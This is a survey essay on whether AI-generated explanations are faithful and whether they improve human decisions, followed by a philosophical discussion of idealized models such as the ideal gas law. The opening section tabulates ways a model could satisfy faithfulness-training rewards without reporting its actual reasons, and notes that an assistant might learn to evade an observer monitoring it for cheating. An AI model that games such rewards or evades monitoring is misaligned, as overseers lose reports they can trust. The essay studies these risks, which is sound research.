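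In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that helped another model predict the answer to a changed question, much as the 2020 training game did. For planted hints, this raised the other model's score for detecting the hints' influence by 35 points. For more general changes to the question, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer, so the trained models may mostly have learned to report one kind of influence.

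| What the training rewards | How a model could satisfy it without reporting its reasons |
|---|---|
| A judge can predict the correct label (MARIO) | Argue for the label and leave out the hint |
| The model names the most influential word (Doi and colleagues) | Name words that would influence most models |
| The explanation mentions an edit only if it changed the answer (Cheah and colleagues) | Repeat the word without saying that it mattered |
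| Another model can predict the answer to a changed question (Hase and Potts) | Use wording that works for that particular model |
| The model predicts the effect of an edit (Karvonen and colleagues) | Guess from how models usually respond |

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using accurate reports to train the assistant, for example by penalizing it when the observer reports that it cheated. The assistant might learn to evade the observer instead of learning not to cheat.

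## Do people decide better when they read such explanations?

An explanation can change a decision without improving it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need a task with a known right answer and a comparison group that reads no explanation, or a different one. They also have to record what people decide. Satisfaction ratings like those in the Frogger studies aren't enough, because people can like explanations that don't help them. The usual worry is overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when one should reject it.

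### Reasons with no content

A reason may persuade people just by having the form of a reason. To test this, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university photocopier and ask to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a "placebic" one ("because I have to make copies"), which adds no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

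| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Only the first row fits the claim that any reason will do, though business books and news stories cite this experiment as proof of it. Over both rows, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the placebic one and 62.5% when given the real one. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), that the gap between 37.5% and 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

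A partial replication, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), did not reproduce the result. In its first study, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" worked less well than "because I feel really sick", so people were paying attention to the content. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also did not match the original findings. But the wording differed from the original, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

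The placebic reason was also true, and letting someone copy five pages is hardly a bad decision. The experiment therefore tests how closely people listen, and provides little evidence about whether false reasons lead to bad decisions.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people reported similar levels of trust in intelligent systems whether the explanations were placebic or real. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes later studies with mixed results. In one, placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. In another, placebic explanations increased trust only when readers thought a person had written them. Neither trust nor agreement shows whether people decided well, since that depends on whether the system was right.

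### A placebic control with model judges

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did measure accuracy, but with language models in place of human readers. A program forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris, and the researchers used feature attribution to score each input's influence on the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these figures into short texts. The same two models then made all 2,730 judgments, with or without the texts.

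| Task for the model judges | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, run again as a placebic test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Notice that a forecast is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

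Only the last difference is statistically significant. In the placebic test, some judges received a text about a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for judges who received the correct text and 3.81 for those who received none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence, regardless of its content.

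That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The rise in confidence with the wrong week's text just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and finding no clear difference between the two kinds of text doesn't prove that they have the same effect. The control text also had plenty of content, so it was closer to a false explanation than to an empty reason like "because I have to make copies".

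For the last task, the researchers altered the household's past consumption data to show low consumption in cold weeks and high consumption in warm weeks. Judges should have called the resulting forecasts unreliable, but they did so half as often when they had the texts. For unaltered forecasts, the texts raised the share that judges correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. So the texts mostly made judges more likely to answer "reliable".

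These texts accurately described the attributions for the altered inputs, but they did harm because they presented a strange forecast as if it made sense and didn't warn that the inputs were wrong for the season. The Q-values in Ehsan and Riedl's robot study were also accurate but falsely reassuring. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily reassured, but they did not test this with people.

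### Arguments for wrong answers

Language models can also generate arguments for a wrong answer when prompted to. In one example, the first sentence says that two boys in shorts and sandals are throwing pebbles into water, and the second says the same without mentioning their clothes. The first entails the second. GPT-4's argument for the label "neutral" was that the second sentence is accurate but omits details such as the boys' clothes. That argument relies on an unstated change to the meaning of "neutral".

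The example comes from Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They also had three models defend wrong but reasonable answers to 500 commonsense questions, and asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing each answer was before and after reading the defence. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's defences, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's.

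All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large. The ratings before any defence differed by up to 0.78, apparently for the same answers, so the raters' standards must have varied a good deal. Also, no group rated the answers twice without reading anything in between. Two of the three model judges tested also rated wrong answers as more convincing after reading the defences.

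Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested arguments about right answers as well. They took 100 commonsense questions, with one right and one wrong answer each, and had GPT-4o argue for and against every answer. People gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). An earlier study supplied the ratings without arguments. These are the averages over the two sets of questions:

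| What people read | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in perceived plausibility between right and wrong answers, on questions that people could already judge well by themselves. An argument for a right answer made it seem less plausible to people. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that an obvious answer is "plausible" makes readers doubt that it is obvious. Model judges instead rated right answers higher after an argument for them, so experiments with only model judges would have missed this effect on people.

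Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. About 65% of the time, they said it was based on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

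This result leaves out the cases where people relied on their own knowledge, which is how they would usually catch a mistake. In those cases, they rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 and in right ones at 5.76. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations raised trust in wrong answers. It measured people's stated trust and didn't ask them to accept or reject the answers.

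Conversations with chatbots show a similar pattern. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model could raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. But more of the large changes in belief came from arguing against the theory, and later corrections undid the effect of arguing for it.

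### Checking claims with an explanation

The clearest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, and asked which were true. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool readers. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

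People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Explanations raised this to 74% and the Wikipedia passages to 73%, but people with explanations took about one minute per claim and those with passages two and a half. The averages hide a large difference between the cases where the model was right and those where it was wrong:

| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
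|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Whether explanations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. With these figures, people do better with an explanation than with the claim alone if the model is right more than 35% of the time, because an explanation adds 26 points when the model is right and subtracts 14 when it is wrong. For explanations to beat the Wikipedia passages, the model has to be right about 70% of the time. Both thresholds assume that people would read a better or worse model's explanations in the same way, which they may not. Newer models are more accurate than GPT-3.5, so their explanations might help more on average, but a better average doesn't help someone who relies on a wrong one.

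The explanations also contained the model's verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone, so people may have just copied it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) avoided this problem by including a group that saw only the answer. The 125 participants had finished high school, and each judged eight answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

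| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people judged 53.8% of answers correctly with no explanation and between 56.2% and 60.4% with one. People shown reasoning traces accepted more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, but only by 4 points. These results are more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. With about 200 judgments per group, differences of this size could be due to chance, and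 the main text reports no significance tests.

Other studies that Palod and colleagues review find more overreliance. Kim and colleagues (2025), for example, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

### When an explanation exposes an error

A bad explanation can be useful when its flaws are easy to see. In the fact-checking study, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation stated that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One reader noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim". When people who saw explanations overruled a wrong verdict, they did so because of a contradiction like this in 40.7% of cases. Kim and colleagues likewise found that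 inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with reasoning traces. When participants found a trace unhelpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they usually rejected the answer, and their judgments were correct 66.7% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgments were correct only 55.8% of the time. A confusing trace may be a sign that the problem was hard for the model, in which case a developer who polishes the explanations could remove a useful warning.

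People rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83.0%, against 56.5% for the traces), even though a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered, and the traces were closest to the AI's own work.

Showing people arguments for and against an answer is a more deliberate way to expose errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes settings, models supply arguments and leave the decision to people. A doctor, for example, would see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. In the fact-checking study, this approach raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the model's single verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. At those rates, showing both sides is better only if the model is right less than 60% of the time, or if wrongly trusting it is much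 worse than wrongly doubting it.

Part of the benefit came from the model failing to argue for opposing conclusions as instructed. In 26.9% of cases, readers decided by noticing that both arguments supported the same conclusion. Readers would not have this clue with a model that can argue convincingly for either side.

### Learning from an explanation

An explanation might also teach people something they can use later without it, but the evidence for this is thin. Shymanski and colleagues compared placebic explanations of chess puzzles with actionable ones, which give a player something to act on. People did significantly better on tests after the actionable explanations. Lukassen and colleagues report that these people had found both kinds equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference.

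This suggests that people learn from content they can use, and that the form of an explanation is not enough. It doesn't show whether the content also has to describe how a program chose its move. Lukassen and colleagues' task with five solved examples also tested learning, since the judges had no text for the new case. The improvement from 36.4% to 40.5% was not statistically significant, and the judges were language models.

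### Which inaccuracies matter, and to whom

Most of these experiments varied whether the answer was right. None compared people's decisions when the explanation was true of the model with their decisions when it was false of the model but otherwise just as good. Palod and colleagues come closest, because the model that wrote their one-sided arguments had not produced the answers. People accepted right answers about equally often with these arguments and with the real traces. They accepted slightly more wrong answers with the arguments, but the difference is too small to mean much.

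| Purpose | What the reader received | Effect | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a right answer | Another model's argument for it | Probably helped | People |
| Rejecting a wrong answer | An explanation that contradicted its own verdict | Helped | People |
| Rejecting a wrong answer | An explanation that supported the wrong verdict | Harmed | People |
| Estimating a forecast's error | A text about a different week | No clear effect on accuracy | Model judges |
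| Spotting an unreliable forecast | An accurate text that gave no warning about odd inputs | Harmed | Model judges |
| Learning to solve chess puzzles | A placebic explanation | Less helpful than an actionable one | People |

For predicting what a model will do next, the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study gained confidence from explanations but hardly any accuracy.

How much harm a false explanation does also depends on whether its reader can check it. In Fan and colleagues' study, people's average trust score on easy questions was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They trusted right answers more in mathematics (4.98 to 3.95), but wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 to 4.76). The most trusted explanations of wrong answers tended to combine a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations,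 much as an expert would.

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they could not, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided argument and 56.7% with arguments for and against. When they already knew the solution, they did best with the answer alone (80.0%) or a summary of the trace (79.2%), and worst with arguments for and against (61.5%). These groups are small, but the pattern fits Palta and colleagues' finding that people who could already recognise the right answer to a commonsense question became less sure of it after reading arguments on both sides.

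## How can a false account explain anything?

Scientists often explain things with accounts they know to be false. A textbook explains the pressure in a gas cylinder by assuming, falsely, that the molecules are points that take up no room and never attract one another. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization, and they disagree about whether it can be part of what explains the pressure.

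### The argument from phlogiston

The case against false explanations starts from ordinary speech. A reply on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, considers the claim that Jones died because the butler killed him with an axe. If the butler didn't kill Jones, the claim is false and can't explain the death, however well it fits the evidence.

Factivity is the requirement that an explanation, or the understanding it gives, rest on truths. One can argue for it from phlogiston, a substance that chemists such as Joseph Priestley thought burning things gave off. Lavoisier's theory, in which burning is a reaction with oxygen, slowly replaced this one, as *An example of an historical scientific conception* recounts. The argument is short:

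1. If false accounts could explain, phlogiston would explain burning.
2. Phlogiston does not explain burning.
3. So false accounts cannot explain, and an explanation must be true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Someone might reject the second premise because people sometimes say that a false theory explains a fact, for instance when comparing theories without yet knowing which is right. Woodward, in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, calls such a theory a potential explanation, meaning that it would explain the fact if it were true or close enough to the truth. This is weaker than actually explaining the fact. If the cheese has vanished, it may be *as if* a mouse ate it, but if there was no mouse, that story doesn't explain where the cheese went.

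Phlogiston theory got some things right. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that it correctly described part of the causal structure of the world. Its followers said that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more phlogiston, so they could correctly infer that the candle would last longer in a bigger jar. But metals get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing a substance.

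The first premise is the weaker one because it assumes that if any false account can explain, they all can. Phlogiston might instead fail to explain combustion because it lacks something that useful falsehoods have, though anyone who argues this has to say what that is.

Factivity also creates a problem, because if only strictly true theories explained, science would contain almost no explanations. Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false, and Woodward points out that virtually all known theories are, like Newton's, good approximations within some limited range. Aydinonat's *The puzzle of model-based explanation* presents three claims that are hard to hold together: good explanations are true, idealized models explain, and idealizations are false.

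### One falsehood in two containers

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R as a constant:

PV = nRT

It assumes that the molecules take up no room and do not interact. The van der Waals equation corrects for both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a reflects the attraction between molecules and b the room they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 L²·atm/mol² and b is about 0.0427 L/mol. One mole of it (44 grams) at 300 K, or 27 °C, gives these pressures:

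| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal gas law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 atm | 0.997 atm | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

In the half-litre container, correcting for the molecules' volume raises the predicted pressure from 49.2 to 53.8 atm, and correcting for their attraction then lowers it by 14.4 atm. In the larger container, the same two corrections are about +0.002 and −0.006 atm. The van der Waals equation, which includes both corrections, is also an approximation, but it is much closer than the ideal gas law for the small container.

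The equations also give different results for compressing the gas. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature always doubles the pressure under the ideal gas law, but under the van der Waals equation it multiplies the pressure by 1.99 starting from 24.6 litres and by only 1.55 starting from half a litre. So the ideal gas law describes the effect of compression well in the first case and poorly in the second. The assumption that molecules do not attract one another is equally false in both cases, so its truth alone can't determine whether it can contribute to an explanation.

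### Calculating aid or part of the explanation?

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger thought that falsehoods like this one never explain. *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (Bokulich, 2016) summarises the four marks of a scientific fiction in Vaihinger's *Philosophy of 'As If'* (1911): it departs from reality, its users know that it does, it serves some purpose, and science should eventually eliminate it. Vaihinger thought the purpose was only ever practical, and wrote that a fiction "induces only an illusion of understanding". On his view, an engineer may use the ideal gas law to calculate a pressure of 1.00 atm, but only an account of real molecules would explain that pressure.

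Bokulich accepts all of Vaihinger's marks except the last, because science may keep some fictions permanently, such as rays of light. She also thinks that fictions can give real understanding. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell imagined that electric and magnetic forces travelled through a medium full of spinning vortices with small idle wheels between them. He knew the model was fictional, but by reasoning with it he found that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, and concluded that light is such a wave. Vaihinger could reply that the vortices helped Maxwell discover this truth but don't explain it. The example shows that a fiction can lead to understanding, which a defender of factivity can accept.

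Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a larger role. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022), she compares a model to a paint sample. The sample has a size and a shape, but it draws attention only to its colour, which it shares with the paint in the tin. She calls this exemplification. The ideal gas likewise makes it easy to see a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that also holds for carbon dioxide at low pressure. Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" because their inaccuracy reveals the shared feature.

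Another of her examples comes from population biology, where models treat a species as having infinitely many members, though no species does. In a finite population, chance alone changes how common a gene is, and these changes can hide the effects of other factors. The models remove the effects of chance by assuming an infinite population, so biologists can see what the other factors do.

Michael Strevens uses similar examples to defend factivity. As Bokulich quotes him, an idealized model has two parts. One contains the factors that make a difference to what the model explains, and the other is false but points to things that make no difference. A modeler who sets the attraction between molecules to zero is therefore telling the reader to ignore it. This is good advice at 24.6 litres, if an error of 0.4% doesn't matter, but it would mislead at half a litre, where the attraction makes a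 large difference.

The gas law suits this account because one can correct its false assumptions and see what changes. That may not be possible with other models. Aydinonat reports Collin Rice's objection that the mathematics of many models would not work without the idealizations, and that these often distort the factors that matter. If Rice is right, nobody can separate such a model into a true part that explains and a false part that shows what to ignore.

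Elgin and Strevens also disagree about the equations that describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Strevens regards these as an incomplete explanation because they leave out how any particular pair of species regulates its numbers. Elgin replies that the same pattern holds for cheetahs and gazelles as for starfish and molluscs, and that a detailed account of each pair would hide this. Both could be right, since they are answering different questions. Explaining why gazelles declined in one park requires the details, but explaining why such cycles are so common doesn't.

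### Is the benefit only convenience?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that falsehoods contribute nothing to understanding except convenience. They apply a three-step argument to the ideal gas law and then to several other examples.

First, the assumption that molecules do not interact makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what matters. Second, a more accurate derivation gives the same insight with more work. For one mole, it produces the virial equation:

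PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, C between triplets, and so on. When V is large, all the terms after the 1 are tiny, which leaves the ideal gas law. With the van der Waals figures for carbon dioxide, B is b − a/RT, or about −0.103 litres per mole, so B/V is −0.004 in the larger container and −0.21 in the smaller one. The accurate equation therefore shows that interactions hardly matter in the larger container and matter a lot in the smaller one, without assuming that they don't exist.

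In the third step, Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the idealization is informative only where it agrees with the accurate derivation. If the interactions had not dropped out, treating them as absent would have been misleading, as it is at half a litre.

They apply the same reasoning to models of people. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of actor on a checkerboard and had each one move if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board became segregated even though no actor demanded a majority. Real people cannot move so freely, and laws and racist institutions have caused much of the segregation in American cities. Later researchers replaced Schelling's assumed preferences with ones from surveys and still found that preferences play a part. If they had found that institutions and prejudice caused all the segregation, Schelling's model would have revealed no actual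 cause, however clear its lesson seemed.

Elgin's main reply to this kind of argument is that accuracy can hinder understanding. A listener who hears about the later terms of the virial equation will reasonably assume that they matter, and may wonder why anyone mentioned them if they don't. She also argues that even if someone could calculate in full detail the changing shape of a water drop as it forms and falls from a tap, the calculation would not show that gravity is irrelevant near the moment when the drop breaks off, or that other liquids break in the same way.

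Sullivan and Khalifa doubt that making something noticeable is valuable in itself, since propaganda can also draw attention to false ideas as if they were true. They imagine people who can see that Albert Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas molecules are a community that has banished him. The pretence would lead these people to a truth, but few would say that it helps to explain gases. Sullivan and Khalifa also distinguish understanding a model from understanding the world, since a crackpot theory can be easy to follow without helping anyone understand the world.

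That distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter. Sullivan and Khalifa allow that a model may help scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can follow the model, and that sometimes they can follow only the idealized version. In such cases, nobody could understand the phenomenon without the falsehood. Whether to call the falsehood's contribution "convenience" then depends on whether one sees an explanation as a set of facts or as something a reader must be able to understand.

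### Right dependence, wrong mechanism

The ideal gas law simplifies features that real gases have. Some models go further and include things that don't exist. According to general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time, not a force. Oceanographers still explain the tides by the gravitational pull of the moon and sun. When the two line up, at new and full moon, their effects reinforce each other and the tides are larger than usual. When they are at right angles, the effects partly cancel and the tides are smaller.

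Bokulich holds that this is a genuine explanation because it correctly shows what depends on what. Each body's effect on the tides falls with the cube of its distance. The sun's effect is about half the moon's. If the sun were twice as far away, its effect would be an eighth of what it is now, and the difference between the larger and smaller tides would almost disappear. The model correctly predicts this even though it gets the nature of gravity wrong. Bokulich would require an accurate picture of gravity in an explanation of what gravity is, but oceanographers are asking how the tides depend on the sun and moon.

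James Nguyen (2020), in *Do fictions explain?*, thinks that this example leaves factivity intact. If someone asks why the tides vary over the month, the answer is that they depend on the positions of the earth, moon and sun, and the model represents the positions, the tides and the dependence accurately. The fictional force helps to produce this explanation but isn't part of it. If someone asks instead why the tides depend on those positions, the answer from the model, that a force pulls on the water, is false. One could read "force" as a label for whatever connects the positions to the tides, but then the model no longer contains a fiction.

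This reply is strong for the tides. It preserves factivity, the requirement that explanations be true, by counting only part of the model as the explanation. Much of what an oceanographer would say when explaining the tides is then not strictly part of the explanation.

Sullivan and Khalifa object to another of Bokulich's examples, in which physicists explain patterns in electrons' behaviour using orbits that electrons do not really follow. She argues that this fiction lets physicists answer what-if questions that a purely quantum-mechanical explanation cannot. They reply that she gives no example of such a question, and that a computer could answer one by recalculating with different numbers.

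Woodward's position is close to Bokulich's. He requires an explanation to be roughly right about the values of quantities and how they depend on each other, within the range where people use it, but it can be wrong about what sorts of things exist. Newton's theory explains the paths of the planets, although it is inaccurate where gravity is very strong. By the same test, phlogiston theory fails partly because it gets dependencies wrong, such as how burning changes a metal's weight, and not just because phlogiston doesn't exist.

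### True messages in false sentences

Perhaps the false sentences in an explanation were never meant literally. Fictionalists hold that a literally false sentence can still convey a truth by some systematic rule. For example, "Harry Potter is a wizard" conveys something true about the novels.

Thompson (2021), in *Setting the story straight*, develops such a view of grounding, the relation philosophers have in mind when they say that a ball is coloured because it is green. On the view she explores, the relation does not exist, so every claim about grounding is literally false, but saying that one fact grounds another is a way of conveying that the first explains the second. She calls what the sentence states its literal content and what the speaker conveys its real content.

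One can treat the gas law the same way. Its literal content is that the molecules do not attract one another, and its real content is that their attraction changes the pressure too little to matter here. This distinction also offers a way out of a paradox that Frigg and Nguyen describe in *Mirrors Without Warnings*: acceptable claims must be true, scientific claims must be taken literally, and yet much acceptable science is not literally true. A fictionalist can reject the second claim and keep the first.

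Thompson objects that the simplest kind of fictionalism makes the fiction's usefulness a matter of luck. She therefore prefers a version that treats talk of grounding as a figure of speech for real dependence. For the gas law, the virial equation explains the fiction's usefulness by showing why ignoring attraction causes little error at large volumes. Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, adds that fictionalism about science is an antirealist position, so it may not appeal to those who want scientific theories to describe the world as it is.

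The translation rule also has to be fixed beforehand. Otherwise someone could rescue phlogiston by reading "gives off phlogiston" as "combines with oxygen", and almost any other failed theory in the same way. Bokulich, whom Sullivan and Khalifa quote, similarly requires an explanatory fiction to have a "translation key" that turns statements about the fiction into statements about the real structures or causes. She uses this requirement to exclude theories that fit the observations by luck, such as Ptolemy's astronomy.

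Christopher Pincock argues for full factivity, the view that every genuine explanation consists only of truths. As Aydinonat describes his view, a model may contain falsehoods as long as an appropriate truth underlies each one. For the gas at 24.6 litres, the underlying truth might be that interactions change the pressure by less than 1%, which is false at half a litre. Aydinonat objects that we are no better equipped to find these underlying truths than to solve the original puzzle. The gas is an easy case because we can check the model against a more accurate equation. Without one, scientists might not know whether their idealized model explained anything, even if it did.

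### Using a falsehood without believing it

None of this shows that believing something false is good. Pritchard (2017), in *Epistemically useful false beliefs*, sets six conditions for an interesting case of a false belief that helps people towards knowledge. The person must really believe it, and it must be both false and useful. The benefit must concern knowledge rather than, say, happiness. It must also last and arise systematically from the false belief itself. The last condition excludes luck, such as two mistakes in a calculation that cancel out.

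Idealizations fail the first condition. Scientists who use the ideal gas law know that it is false of real gases, so they accept it for certain purposes without believing it. They would gain nothing by believing it, because the equation would give the same results, and they might miss other possibilities. For example, a chemist who thought that molecules never attract one another would struggle to understand why carbon dioxide can become a liquid.

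Teaching is a harder case, since a simplified account of evolution may leave a student with false beliefs while helping her to learn. Pritchard thinks such beliefs usually help in the short term but do harm in the long term. That seems plausible if nobody corrects them, but less so if the simple version lets the student follow the accurate one later.

### Who has to make the case?

Angela Potochnik takes issue with how philosophers have set up the debate. They usually start from factivity, which she also calls veritism, and ask whether idealizations force them to give it up. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), argues that those who demand truth should have to show why it is worth playing down what falsehoods contribute. She does not claim to have refuted them, only that their view leaves three features of science unexplained:

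- Scientists keep using idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available.
- They give several different explanations of the same thing. For example, one biologist explains cooperation by its benefits and another by the genetics behind it.
- Their explanations reflect what they want to know. In parts of North America, mountain bluebirds settle burnt land and western bluebirds later displace them. A researcher could ask about the food supply, the western birds' aggression or interbreeding, and each question calls for different simplifications.

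Defenders of factivity can explain much of this. Sullivan and Khalifa say scientists may keep an idealization forever because it is convenient, which accounts for the first feature. The other two features fit the idea that there are many truths about bluebirds and researchers choose among them. Potochnik's argument is stronger against those who think scientists should always aim for the most accurate account they can get.

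A 2024 article in Mapping Ignorance is more critical of her earlier work, arguing that she mistakes problems in philosophers' theories of truth for failures in scientists' ordinary understanding of their own models.

Sullivan and Khalifa also place the burden of proof on their opponents, so each side has assigned it to the other. This matters less than it seems, because the sides agree on a good deal. Potochnik says that explanations must undoubtedly meet some requirement of accuracy. According to Aydinonat, she required in earlier work that they depict real causal patterns, and so that they be true about something.

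### What the rival accounts require

Every account of how idealized models help to explain requires the model to be right about something relevant to the question. For Elgin this is the feature the model shares with its subject, for Strevens the factors that make a difference, for Bokulich and Woodward what depends on what, and for Potochnik a causal pattern. Sullivan and Khalifa would add that only this accurate part contributes to the explanation.

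The accounts also limit when a falsehood can be used. Bokulich requires scientists to specify the range in which a model applies and to show that the case at hand falls within it. Elgin limits a model to a purpose as well as a range. Economists studying total sales can treat car buyers as perfectly rational, but a psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars cannot.

The model's success within that range must not be luck, and the evidence for this has to come from outside the model. That evidence may be a more accurate theory, as with the gas, or data about real people, as with Schelling's checkerboard. Without it, a model that seems illuminating is at most a potential explanation.

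Finally, people have to know which parts of a false account not to take literally. Vaihinger and Bokulich make this a condition of using a fiction, and Elgin warns that anyone who looks for idle wheels in a real electromagnetic field has misread Maxwell's model. Someone who doesn't know that the ideal gas law leaves out attraction between molecules will calculate 49.2 atm for the half-litre container and have no reason to doubt it.

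## What can justify relying on an explanation known to be false?

A chemist can rely on the ideal gas law because she knows which of its assumptions are false and roughly when that matters. People who read generated explanations rarely know which parts are false or when the errors matter. Some critics go further and argue that these explanations don't explain anything, so nobody could rely on them as the chemist relies on the gas law.

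### The rationalization objection

The critics' argument, the rationalization objection, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation that a system produces separately from a decision does not report the decision's cause.
2. Whatever does not report the cause of a decision does not explain it.
3. So such an explanation does not explain the decision.

The first premise is too strong. A doctor who had nothing to do with a patient's fainting can still correctly explain it. Producing an explanation separately from what it explains removes one guarantee of accuracy, but the critics need a further reason to think the explanation is inaccurate.

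In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers methods that explain a complicated model by imitating it with a simpler one. She writes that these explanations "must be wrong", because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the simple model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user may not know when.

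This shows that the simple model can't be a perfect copy, but an explanation doesn't have to be one. For example, "The model relied mainly on age" may be true even though it leaves out almost everything about the model.

Rudin's stronger argument is that two models can make the same predictions from different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, a simple model could use race to imitate the predictions fairly well, and its explanation for a prediction could be that the person is black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. It fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

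Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But no one has a similarly simple model that could replace a chatbot.

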